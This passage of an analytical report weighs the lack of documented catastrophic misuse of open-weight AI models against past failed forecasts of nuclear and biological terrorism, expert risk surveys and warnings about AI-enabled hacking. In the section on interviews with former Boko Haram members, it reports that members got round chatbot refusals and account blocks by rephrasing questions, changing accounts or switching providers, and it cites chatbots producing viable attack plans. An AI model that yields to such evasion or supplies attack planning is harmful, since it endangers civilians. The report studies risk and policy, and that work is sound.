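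The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that adopting an innovation takes both money and organisational change. Even an inexpensive one can spread slowly if groups must reorganise to use it. That helps explain why the IRA, with its long-established ways of working, did not take up suicide bombing, while younger groups did. Asking a chatbot for advice requires little money or reorganisation, but starting a biological weapons programme requires a great deal of both, and a free model provides only a small part of what is needed.

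The theories therefore predict that terrorists and criminals will adopt language models quickly for advice, translation and planning, but slowly for anything that requires a laboratory. Some terrorism scholars reached a similar view in 2026, arguing that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without fundamentally changing what they can do, and that many of the feared uses remain hypothetical. They argued that terrorists have historically adopted new means of communication early, from newspapers to social media, but preferred familiar and available tools for attacks.

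Tech Against Terrorism accepted nearly all of this reasoning but reached the opposite conclusion, that a powerful open-weight model with its safeguards removed is almost an ideal technology for terrorists by the sceptics' own criteria. Once someone has it running, such a model is cheap, simple and adaptable, and nobody can log its use or cut off the user's access.

The reply shows that terrorists would probably adopt such a model, but not what they would gain from it. Mobile phones meet the same criteria, and terrorists everywhere adopted them without becoming able to cause epidemics. The sceptics rely too much on a distinction between efficiency and new capability. If a project needs ten specialists and AI lets two people finish it, a group with only two people has gained a new capability, even if AI only speeds up each task. This has already happened in some cyber intrusions, but there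 is no comparable case in biology.

### Interviews with former Boko Haram members

The best evidence on how quickly an armed group adopts language models comes from northeast Nigeria. In the summer of 2025 and early 2026, Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram (Juelich 2026, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*). The movement's insurgency has killed about 43,000 people since the early 2000s.

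Foreign trainers, some linked to the Islamic State, taught selected commanders how to use chatbots. A former commander described a session in 2023 or 2024 at which dozens of members sat around a large screen while outsiders coached them (Chow, 2026, *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*). The trainers brought laptops with encryption software. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that sessions continued until 2025 and that one drew 30 to 50 leaders and fighters.

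Both main factions then set up AI units, which had 5 to 20 members according to ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools, so they sent questions to commanders or the unit, whose members asked the chatbots and passed the answers down. The units also managed paid subscriptions to several platforms. In Jackson's terms, the factions had created a way to acquire knowledge, spread it and keep it when individuals left.

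Former members said they asked chatbots for help with explosives, captured weapons, drones, tactics and reviews of failed attacks. In one case, the chatbots helped them work out how to get motorcycles across defensive trenches. They also said their bombs became more powerful, and one fighter said the group had learned from AI to send 20 men on some missions where it would once have sent 200.

These are serious gains if the accounts are accurate, but they are hard to measure. The members were recalling events from months or years earlier, and both sides in the war were learning from experience anyway. HSToday notes that the study does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. ASIS quotes a stronger claim, that several improvements together enabled complex operations that "would be impossible with any single enhancement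 alone". But that compares a combination of AI uses with a single use, so it does not show what the group could have done without AI.

The tools included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Meta and DeepSeek had published the weights of the models behind their chatbots, but HSToday, ASIS and Chow describe the group using online services and mention no model that it ran on its own laptops. When a service refused a request or blocked an account, members rephrased the question, changed accounts or tried another company. These refusals and blocks evidently did not push the group to run private copies, even though it had laptops and technical support. Juelich also cites a finding by the US Government Accountability Office in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced viable attack plans for its investigators. As long as online services give this much help,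 terrorists have less reason to download a model. This is one possible reason, unrelated to the safety of open-weight models, that no catastrophic misuse of them has been documented.

Some former Boko Haram members were open to using mass-casualty weapons, but as far as is known, AI has only improved the conventional operations the group already carried out.

### Whether the tool can teach its own use

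Trainers were teaching Boko Haram to use chatbots within about two years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and possibly within a few months. ASIS reports that most of the use in the study dates from 2024. This uptake was faster than any in the table of earlier technologies except the spread of suicide bombing within Lebanon, and it happened in a poor region at war.

A chatbot should be quicker to adopt than a drone because users can ask it how to use it instead of reading a manual. ADF Magazine quotes a former member who described typing a question or speaking it aloud and getting a detailed answer, so even people who read poorly can use one. Yet the factions needed repeated in-person training, laptops from abroad and someone to call when a model refused. Part of that effort went into evading safeguards, which would be unnecessary with an open-weight model that had none. Running a capable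 model privately takes some technical skill, but a chatbot can help with that too.

AI models are best at teaching what people can put into words. Kempkey and colleagues argue that conflict zones give people practical experience of using weapons under real conditions, which open AI models cannot provide. They find that people have so far carried human skill out of those zones, not knowledge of AI. A fighter who learns from a chatbot how a drone works still has to practise flying it. In hacking, by contrast, an AI agent can do much of the work itself, so someone can adopt it without first learning to hack. This is probably why hackers have adopted AI agents faster than terrorists have adopted most weapons.

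Adopting a tool is only the first step towards an attack. A group may learn to use a model in a week and then need years to recruit people, obtain materials and build a working weapon. Aum had enthusiastic scientists from the start, but its biological programme produced nothing usable in several years.

### What lags the null record allows

If a lag of $L$ years must pass after a model's release before anyone can use it in a catastrophic attack, only the time after that lag counts as exposure. With a hazard of $h$ attacks a year from then on, the chance of an empty record is

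$$e^{-h(T-L)} \quad \text{for } L < T$$

and 100 percent for any longer lag. The table assumes a rate of one attack a year once the lag is over, and that the public would learn of every case.

| Lag after release | Chance of no attack if Llama 2 was capable enough | Chance of no attack if gpt-oss-120b was the first capable enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 26% |
| 1 year | 9% | 72% |
| 2 years | 25% | 100% |
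| 4 years or more | 100% | 100% |

The absence of documented catastrophic misuse is strong evidence against only one scenario, in which a model as weak as Llama 2 was enough for an attack, attackers needed less than about five months to use it, and they then attacked every year. It is compatible with any longer delay, and with no delay if attacks are rare or need a better model, so nobody can estimate the delay from this absence alone.

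For biological attacks, a lag of several years between a tool's release and its use is plausible. Open models have probably offered novices the kind of help OpenAI treated as High for only 5 to 11 months, so if the lag is even one year, we would expect no attack that used this help yet, even if the models are dangerous. Attempts are also rare enough that there would likely be no attacks on record even without a lag.

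Slow adoption is a poor explanation for the absence of catastrophic cyberattacks. By August 2026, state-backed groups were using DeepSeek throughout their operations, and forum users were discussing the misuse of GLM-5.2 nine days after its release. The people who adopt these tools fastest mostly want money or secrets, and they would gain little of either by destroying $1 billion of property.

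## Forecasts of nuclear and biological terrorism that did not come true

Nuclear terrorism is the closest precedent for the absence of documented catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, some of the best-known security experts in the United States predicted that terrorists would probably explode a nuclear bomb within about ten years. As of early December 2026, no terrorists have done so. The periods covered by similar forecasts about biological weapons have also passed without a known mass-casualty attack.

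According to *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer warned in 1946 that three or four people could smuggle in the parts of an atomic bomb and blow up New York. In the early 1970s another physicist, Theodore Taylor, called the problem "immediate". After 2001, experts began to attach probabilities and deadlines to their warnings, which can now be checked.

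### Allison's bet

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former Pentagon official, made the most famous forecast. In *How to Stop Nuclear Terror* (2004), he wrote that unless Washington changed course, a nuclear terrorist attack on the United States would be "more likely than not in the decade ahead". He repeated the forecast in his book *Nuclear Terrorism*, published the same year, on the condition that governments "keep doing what they are doing today".

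Allison also bet colleagues $51 against their $49 that an act of nuclear terrorism would happen before December 31, 2014, and lost. *Nuclear Terrorism* (Allison, 2018), an article with the same title as the book, describes the forecast as worldwide, although the 2004 passages above name the United States. The worldwide forecast was more likely to come true than one limited to the United States, but it also failed.

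### The Lugar survey

In June 2005 Lugar, chairman of the US Senate's foreign relations committee, published estimates from 85 security experts, including Allison, in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005). He had sent out 132 questionnaires and warned that the result was not a scientific poll. The nuclear question covered any attack "involving a nuclear explosion", including one by a government, though 79 percent of the experts thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry one out. The biological and chemical questions covered a major terrorist attack "that inflicts numerous fatalities", and the radiological question covered a dirty bomb affecting a major part of a city.

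| Type of attack | Average, next 5 years | Median, next 5 years | Average, next 10 years | Median, next 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 16.4% | 10% | 29.2% | 20% |
| Biological | 19.7% | 10% | 32.6% | 20% |
| Chemical | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% | 15% |
| Radiological | 27.1% | 25% | 39.8% | 40% |

The averages are mostly higher than the medians because a few people gave very high numbers. Four experts put the ten-year nuclear risk at 100 percent, and they were wrong.

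The ten years passed without a nuclear attack, a major biological attack or a dirty bomb in a city. If the three risks were independent, the average answers implied a 29 percent chance of that outcome, so it was only mildly surprising and is weak evidence that the group was wrong. The chemical forecast is difficult to score because insurgents did use crude chemical weapons and the question did not define "numerous" deaths.

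The survey's clearest error was on a different question, how many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons. The median expert expected four to do so within ten years, but at most one did, North Korea, which first tested a bomb in 2006.

Some people exaggerated the survey's results when they repeated them. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) collects reactions to the survey, including a headline that gave a 70 percent chance of a nuclear terrorist act, although Lugar's 70 percent was an upper figure for all four types of attack combined. It also includes a complaint by Carl Bialik of the Wall Street Journal that arms experts are naturally inclined to overstate risks, since a greater risk makes their expertise more valuable. His suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much the experts exaggerated. The forecast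 of four new nuclear states is better evidence of a bias.

### Bunn's model

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, tried to break the risk into parts that people could argue about separately. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, assumed that two terrorist groups in the world were capable of nuclear terrorism and that each had a 30 percent chance per year of trying to get a weapon or the material for one. They could do so in four ways:

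| Route | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that it works | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft with inside help | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| A gift or sale from a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The products add up to a 20 percent chance of success per attempt. Bunn then assumed a 40 percent chance that the group could turn what it had acquired into a working bomb, and a 70 percent chance that it would deliver and detonate it. That makes $0.20 \times 0.40 \times 0.70 = 0.056$, or 5.6 percent per attempt. With 0.6 attempts a year, the yearly and ten-year risks are

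$$1 - (1 - 0.056)^{0.6} \approx 0.034 \qquad\qquad 1 - (1 - 0.034)^{10} \approx 0.29$$

Bunn's ten-year figure of 29 percent matches the Lugar average by coincidence. Bunn called the inputs "one plausible estimate" and invited readers to substitute their own. Halving the chances of acquiring the material and of making a bomb from it lowers the ten-year risk to 8 percent, and Bunn noted that some analysts preferred 1 percent.

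A good part of Bunn's 29 percent estimate of the ten-year risk came from assuming that some attempts had gone undetected. He knew of three to six attempts in the previous fifteen years, which suggested a rate of 10 to 20 percent per group per year, but he used 30 percent to account for undetected ones. With the known attempts alone, the same model gives a ten-year risk of 11 to 21 percent.

### Garwin and the Graham-Talent commission

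Richard Garwin, one of the designers of the hydrogen bomb, estimated in 2007 that the chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year was 20 percent, or possibly 10 percent. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2007) pointed out that 20 percent a year compounds to nearly 90 percent over a decade, and would have put the risk about ten times lower.

In December 2008 a commission set up by Congress and led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent unanimously warned that, unless the world acted decisively and urgently, it was "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013, and that the weapon was more likely to be biological than nuclear. The commission later repeated the warning (Commission on the Prevention of Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation and Terrorism, 2010). According to the Arms Control Association, one of the commissioners,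 Henry Sokolski, later criticised the prediction.

Like the Lugar survey, the commission set no minimum number of deaths, so a defender of its forecast could cite small attacks with toxins or chlorine, but the mass casualties it warned of did not occur.

These similar forecasts from several experts were not independent. Allison answered Lugar's survey and, as the Belfer Center announced, sat on the commission. Bunn worked at the Belfer Center, which Allison directed.

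### The bet between Rees and Pinker

The outcome of the best-known bet on a biological catastrophe was disputed. In 2002, the British astronomer Martin Rees predicted that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. "Bioerror" meant an accident as harmful as an attack. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker bet against him in 2017, and the Long Now Foundation's *12 long bets and predictions about 02020* lists the stake as $400.

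Rees expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be capable of causing a biological disaster. Pinker replied that very few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of those have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a pathogen. The absence of such a disaster could mean that Rees was right about how many people would be capable but hardly any of them wanted to cause one, or that the skill spread more slowly than he expected.

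COVID-19 then caused more than a million casualties within the time limit. Rees had won his bet with Pinker if the virus escaped from a laboratory, and lost it if the virus came from an animal. The two men agreed at once to wait for better evidence, as they explain in a joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021). In 2022 they agreed that Rees would win if at least two of eleven listed public health agencies had said by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), resolved to "No", and Pinker won.

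The science writer Matt Ridley, who believes the virus leaked from a laboratory, had complained in advance that the rule almost guaranteed this result. Most agencies on the list had never taken a position, one was Chinese, and another, Public Health England, no longer existed. Pinker told Ridley he would put the chance of a leak at 60 percent. In *Betting men*, Pinker (2024) accepted that winning the bet did not settle the scientific question.

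Others lean towards a natural origin for COVID. In the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, members of a World Health Organization advisory group write that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* reports that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, still favoured a natural origin in a poll held to settle a later and much larger bet.

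The bet was settled by what agencies were willing to say, which is only loosely connected to what happened in Wuhan. The absence of recorded catastrophic misuse of open-weight models has a similar weakness, because only publicly documented cases count. But neither of the main theories about the origin of COVID-19 involves a deliberate attack, so the "bioterror" half of the prediction failed under either one.

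### Mueller's twenty steps

The political scientist John Mueller thinks that nuclear terrorism has not happened because it is nearly impossible. Mueller (2008), in *The Atomic Terrorist*, describes a series of "independent barriers", such as obtaining highly enriched uranium, recruiting specialists and keeping the whole project secret for a long time. Mueller's argument uses about twenty such steps and draws on the work of Michael Levi, another nuclear terrorism scholar, as Kwok recounts in a University of Ottawa paper. Failure at any step ends the plot. If the terrorists have an even chance at each one, their chance of completing all twenty is

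$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}050{,}000}$$

This calculation is correct only if the steps are independent and the group gets one try at each. Neither assumption is very realistic. A group that can steal uranium is probably also better than average at recruiting engineers and keeping secrets. Suppose 1 percent of groups have a 90 percent chance at every step, and the rest have slightly less than a 50 percent chance, so that the average at the first step is still 50 percent. The chance that a randomly chosen group succeeds is then about 1 in 800, more than a thousand times Mueller's figure.

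Retries matter even more. If the group can try each step twice, its chance of completing each step rises from 50 to 75 percent, and its overall chance rises to 1 in 315. Three tries at each step raise the overall chance to about 7 percent, above Bunn's 5.6 percent per attempt.

Mueller partly answers this by noting that some failures are final, because a botched theft or a recruit who talks to the police can end the project and put its members in prison. But nobody knows how many of the twenty steps are like that. Twenty steps with an 87 percent chance of success at each would give Bunn's 5.6 percent. The difference between "one in a million" and "one in eighteen" therefore depends mostly on whether a competent group's chance at a typical step is nearer 50 or 87 percent, which no data on nuclear terrorists could settle.

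Levi's own conclusion was milder than Mueller's. He stressed that a plot has to get past many obstacles, so defenders can do a lot of good without being perfect at any one of them. Brian Michael Jenkins, a terrorism researcher at RAND, put more weight on motive. He had argued since the 1970s that terrorists mostly wanted an audience rather than mass casualties, though he later accepted that some groups wanted both.

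Some research reactors with highly enriched uranium had no more protection than a night watchman and a chain-link fence. Terrorists had overcome much stronger defences elsewhere, yet no confirmed terrorist attack on a nuclear site was clearly meant to steal a weapon or material. This is the best evidence that terrorists' motive or ability was weak. Bunn found it puzzling, and suggests that terrorists may not have known which sites had the material, may have feared the manhunt that would follow, or may not have been ready to build a bomb.

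### Secured material, police work and luck

Allison gives much of the credit to prevention. As the Soviet Union was collapsing in 1991, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney said that even if the Soviets kept control of 99 percent of their nuclear weapons, as many as 250 could go missing. Twenty-five years later, nobody had found a loose one. The number of countries with material usable in a nuclear bomb fell from 52 in 1991 to 24 in 2016. Ukraine gave up the last of its material, enough for several bombs, by 2012, two years before Russia invaded Crimea and armed groups began seizing government buildings. The campaign against al-Qaeda also killed or captured most of the people who had planned the September 11 attacks.

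These are real achievements, but they don't show that an attack would have happened without them. Allison admits that the absence of any kind of attack on the scale of September 11 is a wider puzzle. He thinks that soon after 2001, someone betting that the United States would go sixteen years without a terrorist attack killing more than 100 people could have got odds of 1,000 to 1. Securing uranium cannot explain why nobody killed that many people there with guns or trucks. Allison's best guess is that terrorists had plenty of motive and opportunity but were poorly organised and "technically challenged".

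The last possible explanation for the absence of the predicted attacks is luck. In *The Assumptions Behind the Assumptions in the War on Terror*, the legal scholar Anderson frames the choice as successful prevention or "happy fortuity", and asks how anyone would know which it was.

### What two empty decades are worth

Allison was not persuaded that his 2004 estimate had been wrong. In the 2018 article, he compares it to a coin with a 51 percent chance of landing heads. It would be no surprise for the coin to land tails once, and it would land tails twice in a row about a quarter of the time. He then forecast the same odds for a second decade, with a 51 percent chance or higher of a nuclear terrorist attack somewhere in the world by the end of 2024. That deadline has also passed without an attack, which corresponds to two tails in a row.

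Two tails are weak evidence, but they are not nothing. Suppose that someone in 2005 gave equal odds to two views: that there was a 50 percent chance of an attack in each decade, and that the risk was negligible. Two decades without an attack had a 25 percent chance on the first view and a chance of almost 100 percent on the second. The first view should therefore fall from 50 percent to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.25}{0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.5 \times 1} = 0.20$$

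The next table does the same for the other forecasts, giving each one even starting odds against the view that the risk was negligible. It applies Garwin's one-year estimate to all twenty years, which is more than he claimed.

| View of the nuclear risk | Chance of an attack per decade | Chance of none in 20 years | Probability of the view afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garwin, 20 percent a year | 89% | 1% | 1% |
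| An even chance per decade, close to Allison's view | 50% | 25% | 20% |
| Bunn's worked example | 29% | 50% | 33% |
| Lugar survey, median | 20% | 64% | 39% |
| 1 percent a year | 10% | 82% | 45% |
| 1 percent a decade | 1% | 98% | 49.5% |

The absence of a nuclear terrorist attack so far refutes Garwin's figure, if he meant it to apply to later years as well, and is strong evidence against Allison's. It is only weak evidence against a risk of 1 percent a year, which would still be alarming for an event that could destroy the centre of a city. Allison wrote that it would take "a lifetime of successive decades" to show that his estimate was wrong. That overstates the time needed, because at 51 percent per decade the chance of no attack falls below 5 percent after about 42 years, and nearly half of that time has passed.

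According to Bunn, there were probably no terrorist groups both willing and able to attempt nuclear terrorism before the late 1980s. The earlier decades therefore add little evidence to the twenty-year record, even though nuclear weapons have existed since 1945. The same problem arises in deciding when exposure began for open-weight models.

The record for open-weight models is far shorter. If the person in the example had seen only 3.4 years without an attack, the time since Llama 2's release, their confidence that there was an even chance of an attack per decade would have fallen only from 50 percent to 44 percent.

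### The prevention problem

Allison and the commission both made their forecasts conditional on governments failing to act. If governments act on such a warning and the disaster does not happen, the forecast looks like a false alarm, even if it was right about what would have happened otherwise.

Pinker cited the fear that the "Y2K bug" would make computers fail at the start of 2000 as a doomsday prediction that proved false. Programmers spent years fixing the bug beforehand, so the prediction may have proved false because people acted on the warning.

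There are three possible explanations for the absence of nuclear terrorist attacks. The risk may always have been negligible, it may have been 50 percent per decade until governments cut it to almost nothing, or it may have stayed at 50 percent and the world was lucky. Someone who gave each explanation a one-third chance in 2005 should now give 44 percent to negligible risk, 44 percent to successful prevention and 11 percent to luck. More decades without an attack would make luck less plausible but would not separate the other two, because an attack is very unlikely under either. Those two have opposite policy implications, since governments could safely relax if the risk was always negligible, but relaxing would bring the danger back if prevention worked.

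Partial success is almost as hard to detect. Bunn estimated that better security at nuclear sites could cut the ten-year risk of nuclear terrorism from 29 to 14 percent. That would roughly halve the risk, but it would raise the chance of a decade without an attack only from 71 to 86 percent. At those rates, about 120 years would have to pass without an attack for the evidence to favour the lower risk by ten to one.

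If prevention explains the absence of attacks, there should be signs of serious attempts that it stopped, and attacks should be more likely where it was missing. By 2005 the International Atomic Energy Agency had documented 18 confirmed seizures of stolen bomb material, so theft was a real problem. But none of the known cases seems to have involved a real buyer, and the reactors with chain-link fences went unattacked for years. Bunn warns that competent thieves with real buyers may go uncaught. Even so, this evidence suggests that terrorist demand was weak before most of the security improvements, which counts against prevention as the whole explanation.

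Allison's later judgement makes it even harder to credit prevention for the absence of an attack. The 2018 article lists nine developments that lowered the risk and nine that raised it, including North Korea's growing arsenal and the end of nuclear cooperation with Russia, and concludes that the odds of an attack were still slightly better than even. If that is right, prevention had not reduced the overall risk, and the first decade passed without an attack mostly by luck. The second forecast also took existing prevention into account, so its failure is harder to excuse than that of the first.

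### How far the comparison holds

Nuclear terrorism resembles the catastrophic misuse of open-weight models in that it has never happened, few people seem to attempt it, and many experts have expected it soon. *Notes on 'Atomic Obsession' (2009)*, an online post that looks for lessons about AI in Mueller's work, accepts his claim that nuclear weapons spread less than people first expected. The Lugar experts' overestimate of new nuclear states supports this claim and is a reason to discount confident warnings about AI somewhat, though how much is a matter of judgment.

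The biggest difference is that a nuclear bomb needs a scarce physical ingredient. Allison sums up the problem in *Not If, but When* as "no fissile material, no nuclear explosion, no nuclear terrorism". The world's stock of fissile material is finite and hard to add to, and it can be locked up.

In Bunn's model, the ten-year risk of nuclear terrorism would rise from 29 to 60 percent if a perfect adviser, human or machine, made it certain that terrorists could turn stolen material into a bomb. But even with that adviser, the risk would fall to 4 percent if governments cut the chance of terrorists getting the material from 20 percent to 1 percent.

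Bomb material can be locked up, and the number of countries that have it has fallen. Because this main ingredient stays scarce, a decade without nuclear terrorism is some evidence about the next decade. A year without catastrophic misuse of GLM-5.2 is much weaker evidence about a year with its successor, because nobody can lock up published weights and better models are released every few months.

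Biological weapons are harder to control than nuclear weapons, but an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. Trials with human participants suggest that AI models have so far done little to supply that skill. Governments can make a biological attack harder, but biology has no equivalent of enriched uranium, and they cannot count and guard every ingredient. Rees and Pinker note that a nuclear programme needs conspicuous, specialised equipment, whereas biotechnology uses small-scale tools with many innocent uses, and that hundreds of laboratories study dangerous pathogens.

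Allison's guess that terrorists failed because they were bad at technical work is less comforting now than it was in 2018, because language models offer technical help. Allison warned that if lack of skill was the main obstacle, the situation could change "overnight" once terrorists overcame it. However, the Aum Shinrikyo case suggests that poor organisation can defeat even a group that has trained scientists.

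The nuclear precedent is hardly reassuring about cyberattacks. An intruder needs no scarce material, and many failed attempts have no consequences. In Mueller's calculation, allowing three tries at each step raised the chance of success from one in a million to 7 percent, and an AI agent can repeat some steps, such as searching a program for flaws, hundreds of times in private.

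## Expert forecasts of AI-enabled attacks

Most experts who put numbers on the risk of an AI-enabled catastrophe thought one was unlikely in any given year. By their estimates, the most likely outcome through December 2026 was no catastrophe, so the lack of a documented one does not contradict them. It is stronger evidence against some warnings without numbers, especially those about hacking.

### The 2025 survey on biological risk

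The most widely cited figures come from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study for the Forecasting Research Institute. Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with good forecasting records) how likely humans were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

The median expert said 0.3 percent. The participants then considered 13 things that AI might be able to do by early 2026, and gave a new estimate for each. The median expert put the risk in 2028 at 1.5 percent if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The superforecasters' answers were similar. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament had mostly given lower biological risks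 than experts.

Both groups thought AI would take much longer to reach this level than it did. Most participants expected it after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 matched the top virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The study also asked about the annual risk if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert put it at 1.25 percent, but at only 0.4 percent if governments and companies took two precautions described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Frontier models would have to be closed and protected against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around safeguards, and companies that sell synthetic DNA would have to screen their customers and orders.

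The two precautions together removed about nine tenths of the added risk. But the survey bundled closed weights with protection against jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how much the experts thought closed weights alone would reduce the risk. Developers were still publishing the weights of leading open models in November 2026, so the first precaution is not in place.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reached similar numbers by combining historical cases with expert opinion. In its scenario, AI helps with planning attacks and adds 10 percentage points to the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. The report equates this increase to an average of 12,000 extra deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Estimates from eleven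 reviewers had similar medians.

### Newer surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 people before the results of the eight-week laboratory trial came out, and surveyed 65 of them again afterwards. The median forecaster expected 27 percent of the novices with AI to finish the three core tasks, but only 5.2 percent did. Virologists expected 40 percent and superforecasters 16 percent.

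The same people estimated the chance that humans would accidentally or deliberately cause a major disease outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 percent to 0.2 percent after they learned the results. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, nine raised them and thirty did not change them.

The starting figure of 0.3 percent is surprising because o3 had already passed the virology test by the time of this survey. Forecasters in the earlier survey had said the risk would rise to 1.5 percent once an AI did so. Different people answered the two surveys and the questions were not identical, so the comparison is rough. But people may overestimate how much a new capability will alarm them. The earlier group may also have assumed that an AI able to pass the test would be much more useful in a laboratory than o3 turned out to be.

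*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, comes closer to the yardstick for catastrophic misuse. It asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance of one by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. Both groups thought that if such an event happened at all, there was a one in four chance it would happen by 2031. For the experts, that implies a chance of about 16 percent by 2031, or roughly 3 percent a year.

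Only part of that 3 percent concerns deliberate attacks, and a smaller part concerns open-weight models. Forecasters most often expected the event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They ranked the deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower, alongside transport accidents.

### Amodei's warning to the Senate

Forecasting that AI will be able to help with an attack doesn't mean predicting that someone will carry one out. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that there was a substantial risk of AI supplying the missing knowledge for large-scale biological attacks within two to three years, which put the deadline between July 2025 and July 2026. No such attack is publicly known, but he had not predicted that one would occur.

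The models came close to what he described. In May 2025 Anthropic said it could not rule out that its new model, Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use biological weapons. In the first half of 2026, just before the deadline, open-weight models probably reached the level of biological capability that OpenAI calls High.

But nobody has shown that these models supply everything a novice lacks. In the laboratory trial, which included Opus 4, novices with AI finished no more of the core tasks than those without it. So Amodei was roughly right about what companies would find in their tests, but the practical half of his forecast remains unproven.

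The median estimate in the online post *AI and Biological Risk* was that AI would be able to help novices acquire and use biological weapons by late 2025. The post treated the annual likelihood of a catastrophe as a separate forecast.

Some prominent forecasts barely cover open weights. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a February 2026 post, criticises Amodei's long essay on AI risk, "The Adolescence of Technology", for never mentioning open models. Many of the defences in the essay work only for closed models.

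The post makes the same criticism of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others. Kokotajlo had replied that a small lab might publish a dangerous model in 2028, but that governments with much stronger AI would probably find any terrorists who used it. The post expresses doubt that anyone could set up the surveillance this would require in time. If Kokotajlo is right, years could pass without documented catastrophic misuse even if open models were dangerous.

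### Warnings about hacking in 2026

Events have tested the warnings about hacking more directly. In April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it. Four months later, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that scored nearly as well as Mythos on some hacking tests.

More than a month after that release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that little had changed and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos. Then so many critical software flaws were disclosed in October that people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it. Lambert gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability,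 and accepted that "fine" understated the work needed to fix so much software.

At the end of October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because it suspected hackers of stealing billions. Lambert warns that crypto companies have a long history of being hacked, so the suspected theft is poor evidence of new harm from AI. The measure used here also excludes stolen money.

The three months since GLM-5.3's release are good evidence against an immediate disaster. If such models caused an average of one catastrophic cyberattack a month, the chance of seeing none in that time would be only 5 percent. The same three months are weak evidence against a rate of one a year. Software companies also had the four months between Mythos and GLM-5.3 to find and fix flaws, so the absence of catastrophic attacks since August doesn't show what would have happened if Mythos had leaked in April.

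### The Belfer Center's predictions

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* mainly predicts how an attack may occur, so it is hard to test before one happens. Its threshold for a major attack is almost the same as the one used here.

The prediction that matters most for open weights comes from Stephen Casper, one of the paper's co-authors. He expects a very large AI-enabled terrorist attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards, according to Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. A first major attack that relied on a well-protected closed model would count against this prediction, but a lack of attacks cannot, however long it lasts, because the prediction is only about the kind of model used.

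To make the test fair, someone would have to grade the safeguards of closed models before any attack, because afterwards people could call any closed model that had helped "poorly safeguarded". The prediction also covers both open-weight and closed models, so it could come true without any documented catastrophic misuse of an open-weight model.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has made one of the few attempts to weigh the deaths that open release might cause against the deaths it might prevent. He wrote *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* shortly after the release of Opus 4. In it, he estimated that open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if only well-protected closed models had this ability.

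Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic. Greenblatt put the death toll of COVID-19 at about 30 million and thought open release would raise the chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%" per year. An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points, or some pandemics worse than COVID-19. He also worried that one widely reported attack could inspire others, as has happened with mass shootings in the United States.

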